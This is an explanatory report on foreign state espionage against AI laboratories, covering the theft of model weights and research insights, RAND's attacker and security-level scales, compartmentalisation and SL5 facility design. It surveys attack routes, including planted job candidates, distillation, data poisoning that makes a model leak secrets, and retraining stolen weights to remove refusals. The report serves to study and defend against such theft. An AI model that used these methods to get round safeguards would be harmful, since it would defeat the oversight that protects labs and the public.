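# State espionage against AI laboratories and the value of stolen research

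## What foreign states could take from an AI laboratory

State espionage against AI laboratories is the attempt by a foreign government, or people working for it, to obtain the secrets of organisations that develop advanced AI. The largest include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all American companies. Their models have great commercial value and may have military and intelligence uses. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the US House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. How much that matters depends on how often such theft succeeds and how much it helps the thief, and both depend on what a laboratory has that a spy could take.

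Laboratories build models from data, algorithms and compute, which is the processing power used to train and run the models. Spies cannot copy the chips that supply compute, which fill whole data centres. But data and algorithms are information, and a laboratory may not notice their theft because the originals stay in place.

### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The laboratory stores them as files, and anyone with the files and enough compute can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the files for frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable of their time, in the terabytes. A copy that large is easier to notice leaving a network than an email. But a smaller copy may be enough. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier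 AI models*, that versions keeping only four of every sixteen bits still work reasonably well.

Weights attract thieves because whoever steals them gets a trained model without paying to develop it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). According to RAND, a thief with the weights would need only the compute to run the model and its architecture, the structure set before training begins, which the thief might work out from the weights. Nevo added some engineering skill and called all these requirements minor compared with producing the weights. That is fair for a thief who wants to ask a few dangerous questions, but a state that wants to run many thousands of copies at once needs a data centre large enough to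 do so. In both cases the thief escapes the owner's safeguards, because the owner can't monitor the queries and further training can remove the refusals built into the model.

Nevo said in August 2024 that even in the laboratories most serious about security, hundreds of people had access to the weights, including model developers, infrastructure engineers and researchers who study how models work internally. He used a rough calculation to explain why this worried him. If a company is 98 per cent confident that each of 50 employees will never steal the weights, and their choices are independent, the chance that none of them will is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. The calculation shows how quickly small risks add up, although the assumption of independence is crude and 98 per cent may be too low for carefully vetted staff.

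### Algorithmic insights

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that improves AI systems or makes them cheaper to build or run. It may concern training (a new architecture, a better way of cleaning data), the later work that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, or the running of the finished product. In a second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) stress how much these insights vary in size. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is so compact that participants in the study's workshop thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

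More people usually have access to a laboratory's research techniques than to its model weights, and they are much harder to count. Researchers, engineers and IT staff may all need the same technique to do their jobs, and it ends up in code, design documents, messages, slides for management and people's heads. Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from how a product behaves.

A thief who steals an insight has more left to do than one who steals a model's weights. Using the insight takes compute, data and engineers, although a thief who lacks them can pass it to somebody better equipped. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. Anyone who had stolen the method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model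 they trained afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single model. That seems right for a state with a serious AI programme of its own, but a state with few chips and engineers would do better with the weights.

Insights also lose value once others find them independently or something better replaces them, which can take weeks or years. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a thief who waits too long to use a technique may find that others already have better ones.

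### Training data, plans and conversations

Training data are a less tempting target. The datasets are large, with GPT-4's rumoured to exceed ten terabytes, but RAND pointed out that laboratories scrape much of their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. A foreign developer can do the same. The parts worth stealing are the data that the laboratory made or commissioned privately and its methods for selecting and cleaning the rest, though those methods are algorithmic insights rather than data. The people who prepare data and run training need access to it, and outside suppliers also hold some. A thief with only the data still has to design a model and pay for the entire training run.

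A foreign state needs no compute to use stolen plans and conversations. These include the date of the next product, the results of an unannounced test, a negotiating position, and what a company has told its own government about a model or asked for in return. Executives, board members, policy staff, assistants and anyone else in the meeting know this information. It exists as speech, calendars, slides and email. A foreign ministry can use it the same day, and much of it is worthless after the announcement. Technical secrets come up in the same conversations, so someone listening for business plans may also learn a training method.

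### The routes in

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogue 44 ways to obtain insights. Most fall under five headings, and which of these matters most depends on the asset.

Hacking, meaning unauthorised entry into networks or accounts, is the obvious route to weights, because terabytes have to leave over a network or on a physical device. Recruited or planted staff can reach almost anything. A state may bribe or blackmail an employee, coax secrets out of one in conversation, or send in an applicant of its own. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 filing for a stock-market listing that job-seekers with false identities had targeted it and that it expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they join (reported in Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The security term "insider" covers not only spies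 but anyone with legitimate access who takes or reveals information, whether willingly, under pressure or by mistake. The experts at the RAND workshop on insights worried most about human sources, including careless talk.

A listening device works very well for stealing plans and compact ideas but is almost useless for stealing a file of several terabytes. Constantin also reported that a bug had been found in an OpenAI meeting room. Attackers can also get in through a laboratory's suppliers. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, attackers hid their code in an update to widely used network software. Investigators attribute the operation to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 organisations installed the update, and the attackers picked out more than 200 of them for closer attention.

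The last route is to use the product itself. A customer can ask a model a large number of questions and train another model on the answers. This process, called distillation, passes on some of the first model's abilities without any break-in. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, CISA and the FBI said in September 2026 that China-based AI companies were doing this to American frontier models.

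### Spies, tolerated thieves and ordinary ones

In state espionage, an intelligence service or someone it has tasked collects the information, and the government receives it. A company may also steal for its own profit while its government approves or does nothing to stop it. Ordinary commercial theft involves no government, as when an engineer copies files before leaving for a better-paid job at a rival.

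The line between state espionage and commercial theft is not always clear. Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, found that the hackers who work to Russia's advantage include units tasked by the intelligence services, criminal groups that the state tolerates, and firms that sell services for profit. American counterintelligence officials also see state and non-state actors cooperating against US targets (NCSC, 2024). In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) proposed a scale of state responsibility that runs from "state-prohibited" to "state-integrated" attacks. The European think tank interface uses this scale and calls an operation "state-backed" if the government at least encourages it. By that definition, a company whose government merely ignores its thefts is a commercial thief. Someone with a stricter view of what governments owe each other would count those thefts as state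 espionage, and the total would be higher.

Healey, whose purpose was political, argued that policymakers often need to know who is to blame more than who did it, and that they should hold nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or that their citizens carry out. This approach makes attribution, the judgement of who carried out an operation and for whom, much easier, but it does little to show how much damage the theft did. A thief's nationality is not evidence that a laboratory or ministry in the thief's home country received the files, and unless one did, the theft has not helped the rival state's programme.

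### Judging a threat nobody can count

Intelligence agencies commonly describe a threat in terms of intent and capability. ODNI (2022), the office that oversees the US agencies, gives these two elements in its guidance to other organisations. The *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Clapper, 2015) ranked Russia and China as the leading state threats "based on their capabilities, intent, and broad operational scopes". A third element, opportunity, depends on the target.

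Evidence of intent includes a government's stated priorities and the people its services try to recruit. Evidence of capability comes from past operations against any target, and RAND grades attackers on a five-step scale by people, time and money. Nevo's example of capability was a Chinese rule requiring researchers and companies with a presence in China to report software flaws to the government, which passes them on to its own hackers. Opportunity depends on factors such as how many people can open a file and whether visitors can wander onto the research floor. A state that badly wants the weights and has excellent hackers can still fail against a laboratory that leaves few openings. Strong evidence of intent and capability therefore supports a forecast that a state will try, but does not establish that it has succeeded.

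The public record is not a fair sample of events, which makes it hard to check such forecasts against it. A laboratory that blocks an attempt has little reason to announce it, although failed attempts are some of the best evidence of intent. Successful attempts may go unseen. The SolarWinds attackers spent about 14 months inside their targets before anyone noticed. Nevo said that China was exploiting a flaw in the same company's software at the time, in a narrower operation that hardly anyone now discusses. Victims who do discover a theft tend to play down the damage, and governments classify it. RAND's 2024 catalogue included a few methods of attack on the word of several experts, with no public evidence to cite. Press coverage is therefore skewed towards clumsy thieves and losses that the owner could admit without much harm. The best-known leak of a capable model, Meta's Llama in 2023,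 was easy to admit because Meta had been giving the weights to almost anyone who asked and meant to publish them anyway.

A lack of public reports is weak evidence that a laboratory's weights have not been stolen. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some state has stolen them, and that one in five such thefts would become public. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate only to about 44 per cent. This calculation does not justify assuming that a theft has occurred either, because the initial 50 per cent was a judgement made without cases to count.

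### Three meanings of "value"

People who put a figure on a stolen secret may be estimating any of three quantities. The thief's counterfactual gain is how much better its position is than it would have been without the secret. The owner's loss is the sales, bargaining power or lead over rivals that the laboratory loses through the theft. The recreation cost is what someone would have to spend to produce the asset again from scratch.

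The RAND researchers use all three measures, sometimes close together. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that stolen weights let a thief avoid spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a recreation cost. In the same interview he said they might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, which is a counterfactual gain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that leaks could erase advantages that took "years and billions of dollars" to establish. The lost advantage is the owner's loss, but the billions are what the owner had spent, and the two need not be equal. Outsiders can estimate the price of a training run fairly easily, which may be why recreation cost is so often used in place of the other two.

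The cost of research, its value to a thief and the victim's loss can differ widely. In an invented example, a laboratory spends $100 million on experiments and finds a training method that would save any large developer $10 million a month. A commercial rival steals the method three months before it would have found it independently. Afraid of losing customers to a cheaper competitor, the laboratory cuts its prices for those three months and gives up $200 million in revenue. A foreign military institute, which sells nothing, steals the same method and would have needed three years to find it independently.

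| | Commercial rival | Military institute |
|---|---|---|
| Thief's counterfactual gain | 3 × $10 million = $30 million | 36 × $10 million = $360 million |
| Owner's loss | $200 million | none |
| Cost of recreating the method | $100 million | $100 million |

The two thefts are identical when measured by recreation cost. The laboratory's accountants would notice only the rival's theft, although the institute gains twelve times as much as the rival. That figure assumes the method stays useful for the full three years. If something better replaced it after six months, the institute's gain would drop to $60 million, and an institute with no chips to train on would gain nothing unless it found a buyer.

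The table does not cover harm to third parties. Nevo was most concerned about somebody using a stolen model "to do something terrible". The model's age matters little to that risk, because a model that can help with an attack can still do so after its owner has released a better one.

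## RAND's levels for attackers and defences

How much protection a laboratory needs depends on whom it wants to stop, because measures that defeat a lone hacker may barely slow an intelligence service. Much of the field matches attackers to defences with two scales from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The study draws on published cases of hacking and espionage and on interviews with 32 experts, including six national-security officials and fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies.

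### Operational capacity and security levels

Operational capacity (OC) grades an attack by the people, time and money behind it. Security level (SL) grades a defence by the attacks it should withstand, so an SL3 system should stop OC3 attacks and any weaker ones.

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
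| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state service, standard operation | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

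The scale grades operations rather than countries, and one state can mount both OC4 and OC5 operations. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. To indicate the volume, it cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A state is therefore more likely to target a laboratory with an OC4 operation than an OC5 one, unless the laboratory's secrets are among the few it wants most.

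The budgets cover only the operation itself. A state service also brings hacking tools, intercepted communications and legal cover that it has built up over decades. An undisclosed software flaw can sell for $2.5 million, but a service that already has one can reuse it for very little, though doing so risks exposing it.

OC3 combines criminal gangs with insiders acting alone, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, because RAND judged that stopping either takes a similar investment. This grouping is awkward in espionage cases because a laboratory can't tell whether an engineer who copies files is acting out of resentment, which counts as OC3, or has been recruited by a foreign service as part of an OC4 or OC5 operation. The engineer has the same access in either case.

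SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice: prompt software updates, strong authentication, and weights kept on servers and never on laptops. At SL3 the laboratory runs a programme to detect insiders, and staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. RAND also wants independent layers of defence, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure doesn't expose everything. It says the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

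### Scoring 38 ways to steal weights

RAND listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, abusing valid credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are physical entry, compromised suppliers, human intelligence (recruiting, pressuring or planting people), attacks specific to AI, and eavesdropping or other unusual access to data or networks.

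The experts estimated how likely a single operation at each level was to succeed with each method. A score of 1 stands for a chance of up to 20 per cent, each further point covers another 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. These are some of the scores that Nevo and colleagues published:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
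| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover of the site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The team showed the experts draft scores, revised them and then held workshops where the experts could debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the team encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought wrong. The published scores are therefore the team's judgment of the experts' central view, and can't be reproduced by averaging their answers. The team set aside an expert's view when known cases contradicted it, for instance if the expert called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

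RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the thief towards the weights, even if more steps remained, so a score is not the chance of losing the weights. Three independent steps that each have a 70 per cent chance of working have only about a 34 per cent chance of all working. A state can also try more than once, and five independent attempts with a 20 per cent chance each give a 67 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The scores are for an average technology company with SL1 defences, so they overstate the danger to a laboratory with stronger ones.

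RAND used the scores to decide the security level at which each countermeasure belongs. A countermeasure is first included at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the method it addresses. The score for planting job candidates first exceeds 1 at OC4, so specific measures against them belong at SL4. But a score of 1 can mean up to a one-in-five chance of success, which a laboratory with a very valuable model may not want to treat as zero.

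Nine of the 38 methods score 1 for everyone below OC4 and more than 1 for states. (RAND counts eight in the body of the study and "about a dozen" in its summary.) These methods include planting job candidates, using financial or legal leverage over the company, and reading the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. A security team that has only dealt with criminals may have no defence against any of them.

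### The same method applied to ideas

In their later study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five classes of attacker and the nine categories of attack method but changed the asset from weights to algorithmic insights. They describe 38 of their 44 methods as inherited and six as new. The lists differ slightly more than this, because the later one drops password cracking and distillation, which were on the 2024 list, and adds separate entries for seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants. Five of the six new methods involve watching, listening or talking: surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading over somebody's shoulder, questioning former employees, and steering an innocent-looking conversation towards a secret. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

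Twenty experts contributed to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person over two days and ten by worksheet. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Four participants specialised in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in human intelligence and three in hardware. Only one was an AI researcher, which is a small number for a study of how security affects AI research.

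Before the workshop, participants answered yes or no to whether attackers could carry out each method and whether defenders could counter it. The team added up the answers, converted them to a five-point scale, and calculated "gap scores" by comparing the attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defences. In a hypothetical case, if a method scored 4 for capability and the measures at the matching security level scored 2, the gap would suggest that the level was too weak. A gap in the other direction would suggest that the level demanded more than necessary. The team used the actual results to adjust the benchmarks.

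The share of yes votes measures how far experts agree, not how likely an attack is to work. If all twenty thought an attack had a 55 per cent chance of working and so answered yes, it would get the highest score, whereas the 2024 bands would have made it a 3. The study doesn't explain how the team turned votes into points, and one chapter describes the ratings only as five-point scores produced by the 2024 method. That chapter refers readers to an appendix for the full results, but the appendix covers a different subject, so outsiders can't see how close any vote was.

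The main finding was that several methods are feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, deception of staff and tampering with the open-source software that AI developers use. Most of these succeed because the defender's people or procedures fail, and they require little skill from the attacker. Only three participants specialised in human intelligence, so the group's particular worry about human sources doesn't simply reflect its members' specialisms.

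This seems to contradict the 2024 scores, which put bribery beyond anyone below OC3. The yes-or-no format may partly explain the discrepancy, but the difference in what is being stolen matters more. An amateur is unlikely to bribe an engineer into copying several terabytes of data, but may well overhear one describing an idea at a conference.

### Compartments and their cost

A laboratory can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but it can't do that with ideas its researchers use every day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore base their five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) on compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups they need. A thief who gets into one compartment learns only part of what the laboratory knows. The insight levels add to the measures for weights, and a laboratory might reasonably choose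 level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas.

The study follows a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how her choices affect a colleague's secret training recipe. Without compartments, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL1 the company's systems are better protected, but any employee, including Dr Chen, can still open the recipe. At ISL2 she asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader. That leader sends a summary that answers her question but leaves out the recipe.

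ISL3 formalises this custom by giving each compartment a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Software logs what passes between compartments. At ISL4 two people must approve Dr Chen's request. Her copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that would identify the copy as hers if it leaked. Each compartment also has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls all her team's computers still can't read the other team's files. At ISL5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her question goes through administrators who have no access to the technical content, and two researchers write the answer. A security officer then checks it, and staff carry it on a storage device to a handover point.

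Stealing everything from a laboratory divided into compartments takes a separate operation against each one. But the divisions also make it harder for the laboratory's own teams to talk to each other, even if no one tries to spy on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the strictest rule, which confines people to one top compartment, is particularly hard on AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

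Other measures intrude on employees' lives. ISL4 includes strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of personal relationships, reviews of publications and social media, and searches at the exit. ISL5 adds a ban on remote work with protected insights, possibly living quarters on site, and a rule limiting access to people cleared by a single country's government. That last rule would exclude many foreign researchers, however trustworthy. The study gives no estimate of the burden in dollars or months. According to the study, the burden is minimal at the first two levels and noticeable at ISL3, while ISL4 and ISL5 would reshape how a laboratory works.

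### What SL5 demands

RAND's 2024 description of SL5 was a list of goals and measures, some of which nobody had yet developed. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, have begun turning it into specifications in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first draft, from March 2026, concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to prepare. It adopts RAND's OC5 as the attacker to defend against.

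The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. It contains "weight enclaves", each confined to one building, where computers run only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data protects the weights even if the other defences fail. At an illustrative rate of 10 kilobytes a second, one terabyte would take more than three years to leave. A one-page description of a training method would take less than a second, so the limit does little to protect ideas.

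The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, with shielding against stray signals and double-door entrances that admit only authorised people. The draft sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each successive tier. Only staff in the top tier may enter a protected area without an escort, and even they may not enter alone.

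These limits could prevent some kinds of training. Developers may spread a training run over several sites, which then have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, any transfer above the enclave's limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of sites synchronising once a day this way, and they accept that training across sites may prove infeasible.

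They also say they don't know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect outside data that an attacker has poisoned, or whether encryption can protect long-distance links from the best-equipped states. Current AI chips fall short too. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a separate processor, and commercial chips aren't designed to resist physical attacks.

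Such a system would be poorly suited to serving millions of customers over the internet, but Thiergart and colleagues intend it for a laboratory that is close to automating its own research. They expect such a laboratory to earn more from using its models for internal research than from selling access to them, so it would lose less from isolation than a company that depends on public products.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and suggested the necessary measures might take five years to develop. That assessment is now out of date for running finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes SL5 facilities for this purpose that builders could start on now with proven technology, including devices that let data flow in only one direction. Their software would be fixed, and physical access and connections would be very limited, so RAND recommends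 the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training and research need frequent code changes and much more human access, and the task force's open questions remain for both.

### Where the experts disagree

In both studies the experts largely agreed about weak attackers and basic defences, but disagreed more as the levels rose. In 2024 some thought that SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Most of the expense of SL4 and SL5 is unnecessary if the first group is right, and won't achieve the protection specified for SL5 if the second is. A published score in the middle of the scale can therefore reflect a split like this rather than agreement.

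The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks that better software could reduce this disagreement by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it. The experts were just as sharply divided over limits on the rate of output. Some thought these would be very useful and hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it. The task force has since made such limits central to its design, although that doesn't settle how much they would harm legitimate work.

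In the study of insights, some specialists in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing, shielded rooms and similar physical security measures were necessary or worth the money, while most people with an intelligence background considered them essential against states. Former intelligence officers may know of operations that never became public, or they may be recommending what their old employers always did. Outsiders can't tell which, because the evidence is secret.

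The argument over productivity was narrower, because both sides accepted that stopping a determined state would require expensive and disruptive security. They disagreed about whether a particular laboratory's secrets were worth the disruption, and a list of attack methods can't settle that.

### A conditional answer

Both RAND studies describe what a laboratory would probably need to protect a given asset from an attacker of a given capacity. Neither estimates how likely such an attack is, which a laboratory also needs to know when deciding how much to spend.

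Suppose a measure would cut an OC4 operation's chance of success from 60 to 20 per cent, and a theft would cost the laboratory $1 billion. If there is a 50 per cent chance of such an operation this year, the measure saves an expected 0.5 × 0.4 × $1 billion, or $200 million. If the chance is 5 per cent, it saves an expected $20 million. If the measure costs $100 million, the laboratory should buy it in the first case but not in the second. RAND's scales don't give the chance of an operation, so the laboratory can't use them to determine which case it is in.

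Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately left out the odds and the stakes. They argue that the right protection for an insight depends on the harm it could enable, how likely others are to find it independently, and the state of competition. They take no position on which insights should be secret and leave each laboratory to decide which of its own are sensitive. The 2024 team also wanted a common language. AI companies had begun to publish policies that tied security to their models' abilities, but had not yet defined concrete measures, and outsiders had no shared terms for judging them.

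Past incidents would in any case have been a poor basis for estimating the odds, since many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. This secrecy is a good reason to ask experts, but it also makes their estimates hard to check. Nevo and colleagues give hundreds of real examples, which show that the methods can work but, without a record of the failures, not how often. RAND scored 38 methods of stealing weights for each of five classes of attacker, and had one known leak of a frontier model, or arguably two, to test those 190 scores against.

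Later documents add little independent confirmation either. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI assets as the most important task. The paper also calls for public investment in protections that companies can't justify commercially. That argument is sound, since a company weighing the $100 million measure above would count its own losses but not the harm to others. But several of the paper's authors also wrote one or both of the RAND studies, and two co-founded Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI laboratories. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations, and RAND gave the disclosure to the independent reviewers. Members of the 2024 team go further in an essay for IFP, an American policy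 institute, and propose a national "sprint" towards SL5. The agreement among these documents shows how far RAND's vocabulary has spread, but it adds little evidence about what attackers can do.

The scores can also become outdated. The IFP essay warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. The scale can account for this because it defines an operation by comparison with a number of skilled people, so an amateur whose software does the work of ten professionals counts as OC3. A laboratory that chose SL2 because it expected only amateurs and opportunists would then have too little protection, even if it faced the same attackers as before.

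## What intelligence agencies say in public

RAND's scales don't give the odds that a state will attack a particular laboratory. Intelligence agencies should be able to estimate those odds better than anyone else, and several publish some of their conclusions. The best-known example is the Annual Threat Assessment, which US agencies must by law give Congress and which deals mainly with the year ahead.

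### Four countries in the 2026 assessment

In its March 2026 report, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), the agencies under the director of national intelligence, called China the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that it aims to replace the United States as world leader by 2030. The agencies credited China's progress to talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. They didn't list theft among the reasons, and they didn't accuse any state of stealing AI technology anywhere in the report's more than 30 pages.

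The agencies discuss spying mostly in a chapter on cyber threats. They call China the "most active and persistent" threat to American government and company networks, and describe Russia as a persistent and advanced one. AI laboratories are presumably among those companies, though the agencies don't name them. Iran has the intent, they say, but its hackers have done best against poorly defended targets. They also report that a group linked to Iran claimed in March to have taken 50 terabytes of data from an American medical technology company. That would be more than enough to hold a frontier model's weights, based on RAND's 2024 estimate, but the 50-terabyte figure comes from the hackers.

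The passage on North Korea is the most useful to a laboratory. North Korean IT workers use false credentials to get jobs, and the agencies warn that this growing use of insiders threatens even well-defended targets. North Korea mostly wants money, along with information for its weapons programmes. A worker who gets into an AI company this way may therefore be after the salary, but would still have an employee's access to material a buyer might want.

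The U.S. Intelligence Community's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* was more direct. Its chapter on China named AI as a priority and listed intellectual property theft and cyber operations among the means China used to speed up its research. The 2026 edition, which is organized by threat and region instead of by country, omits this passage. The reorganization may explain the omission, or the agencies may have revised their view.

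Politics may also explain the omission. The foreword to the 2026 edition credits President Trump with the success of border enforcement. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the agencies gave AI far more space than in the two previous years, yet said almost nothing about its use in disinformation and election interference, which officials had discussed at length in 2024. Because the agencies could have left the passage out for many reasons, its absence is poor evidence that China now steals less.

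### Likelihood and confidence

When American analysts write "likely", they are supposed to mean a definite range of probabilities. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards, gives this scale:

| Phrase | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
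| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

British agencies use a similar scale, in which a "realistic possibility" means roughly 40 to 50 per cent. An ordinary reader could easily take the phrase to mean much less.

Politicians use such words more loosely. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026), the committee's chairman asked Clayton (usually known as Jay), then the nominee for director of national intelligence, whether it was "plausible, if not probable" that China and other adversaries were campaigning against the construction of AI data centres in the United States. "Probable" means 55 to 80 per cent on the scale, which doesn't include "plausible", a word that fits almost any probability above zero. Clayton replied that he didn't know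 whether the agencies had any reporting on the subject.

A confidence level describes the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement rather than the chance of the event. In January 2025, for example, the CIA judged with low confidence that the Covid-19 pandemic was more likely to have come from research than from nature. It put the probability of a research origin above one half but considered the support for that judgement weak. Under the directive, analysts should not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

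Suppose one analyst knows of 20 laboratories and believes that a foreign service has attacked 13 of them, while another knows of 200 and believes that it has attacked 130. Both would put the chance that the next laboratory has been attacked at 65 per cent. If the next ten have not been attacked, the first analyst's figure drops to 43 per cent and the second's to 62. The second analyst had reason to be more confident from the start, provided the reports were equally reliable.

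The agencies wrote in the 2026 assessment that hackers from the four states, along with ransomware groups, "almost certainly will continue malicious cyber activities" because of the intelligence and money they gain. The directive defines "almost certainly" as a probability of 95 to 99 per cent. The prediction is very safe, because all of these hackers have been active for years and the agencies didn't say whom they will attack.

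Estimating a laboratory's risk of having a model stolen requires at least two estimates beyond the chance that the hacking continues. If that chance is 97 per cent, the chance that some of the hacking is aimed at the laboratory is 50 per cent, and the chance that such an attack succeeds is 20 per cent, the overall risk is about 10 per cent. If the chance of success is 60 per cent instead, the risk is about 29 per cent. The agencies published only the first figure, and the other two, which are invented, determine almost the whole result.

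The agencies also gave no confidence level anywhere in the document, so readers can't tell whether the forecast rests on intercepted orders or on past habits. Some judgements don't state a likelihood either. In 2025 the agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, but in 2026 they stated the aim as fact. They may have become more certain, or an editor may have shortened the wording.

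### Warnings from officials who make policy

The White House was blunter than the agencies. In April 2026, five weeks after the agencies published their assessment, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the government had found industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, to extract American frontier models. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he added that the thieves could not reproduce the models' full capabilities. Somebody with the weights could reproduce them, so Kratsios was probably describing distillation, the subject of the advisory that three agencies issued in September. The word "espionage" in the headline might suggest a much more damaging theft.

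In August the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) accused "potential adversaries" of trying to steal American intellectual property, sensitive data and emerging technologies. The accusation may well be true, but it is used to support a policy argument that the country must move decisively to keep its technological lead.

Since October, Jay Clayton has been responsible for both intelligence and much of AI policy. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, would also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. He chairs the administration's AI task force, which is focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). Less than two weeks after his appointment,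 he warned that AI was amplifying the risks to American digital infrastructure and linked the arrest of a former OpenAI employee to competition in AI, according to *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (EconoTimes).

This arrangement could get intelligence to the companies faster. But they now hear about the threat from an official who also helps decide what the government will demand of them, and they can't see the evidence.

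Clayton told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that his public statements would "always reflect current IC [intelligence community] intelligence assessments" and that analysis would meet the standards of Directive 203. The senators then asked whether he would correct a senior official who made false claims about foreign interference in elections. He promised to give accurate intelligence to the president, policymakers, military commanders and Congress, but didn't promise to correct the record in public. If he took the same approach to AI, an official could exaggerate a theft of research and the public might never hear that the agencies disagreed.

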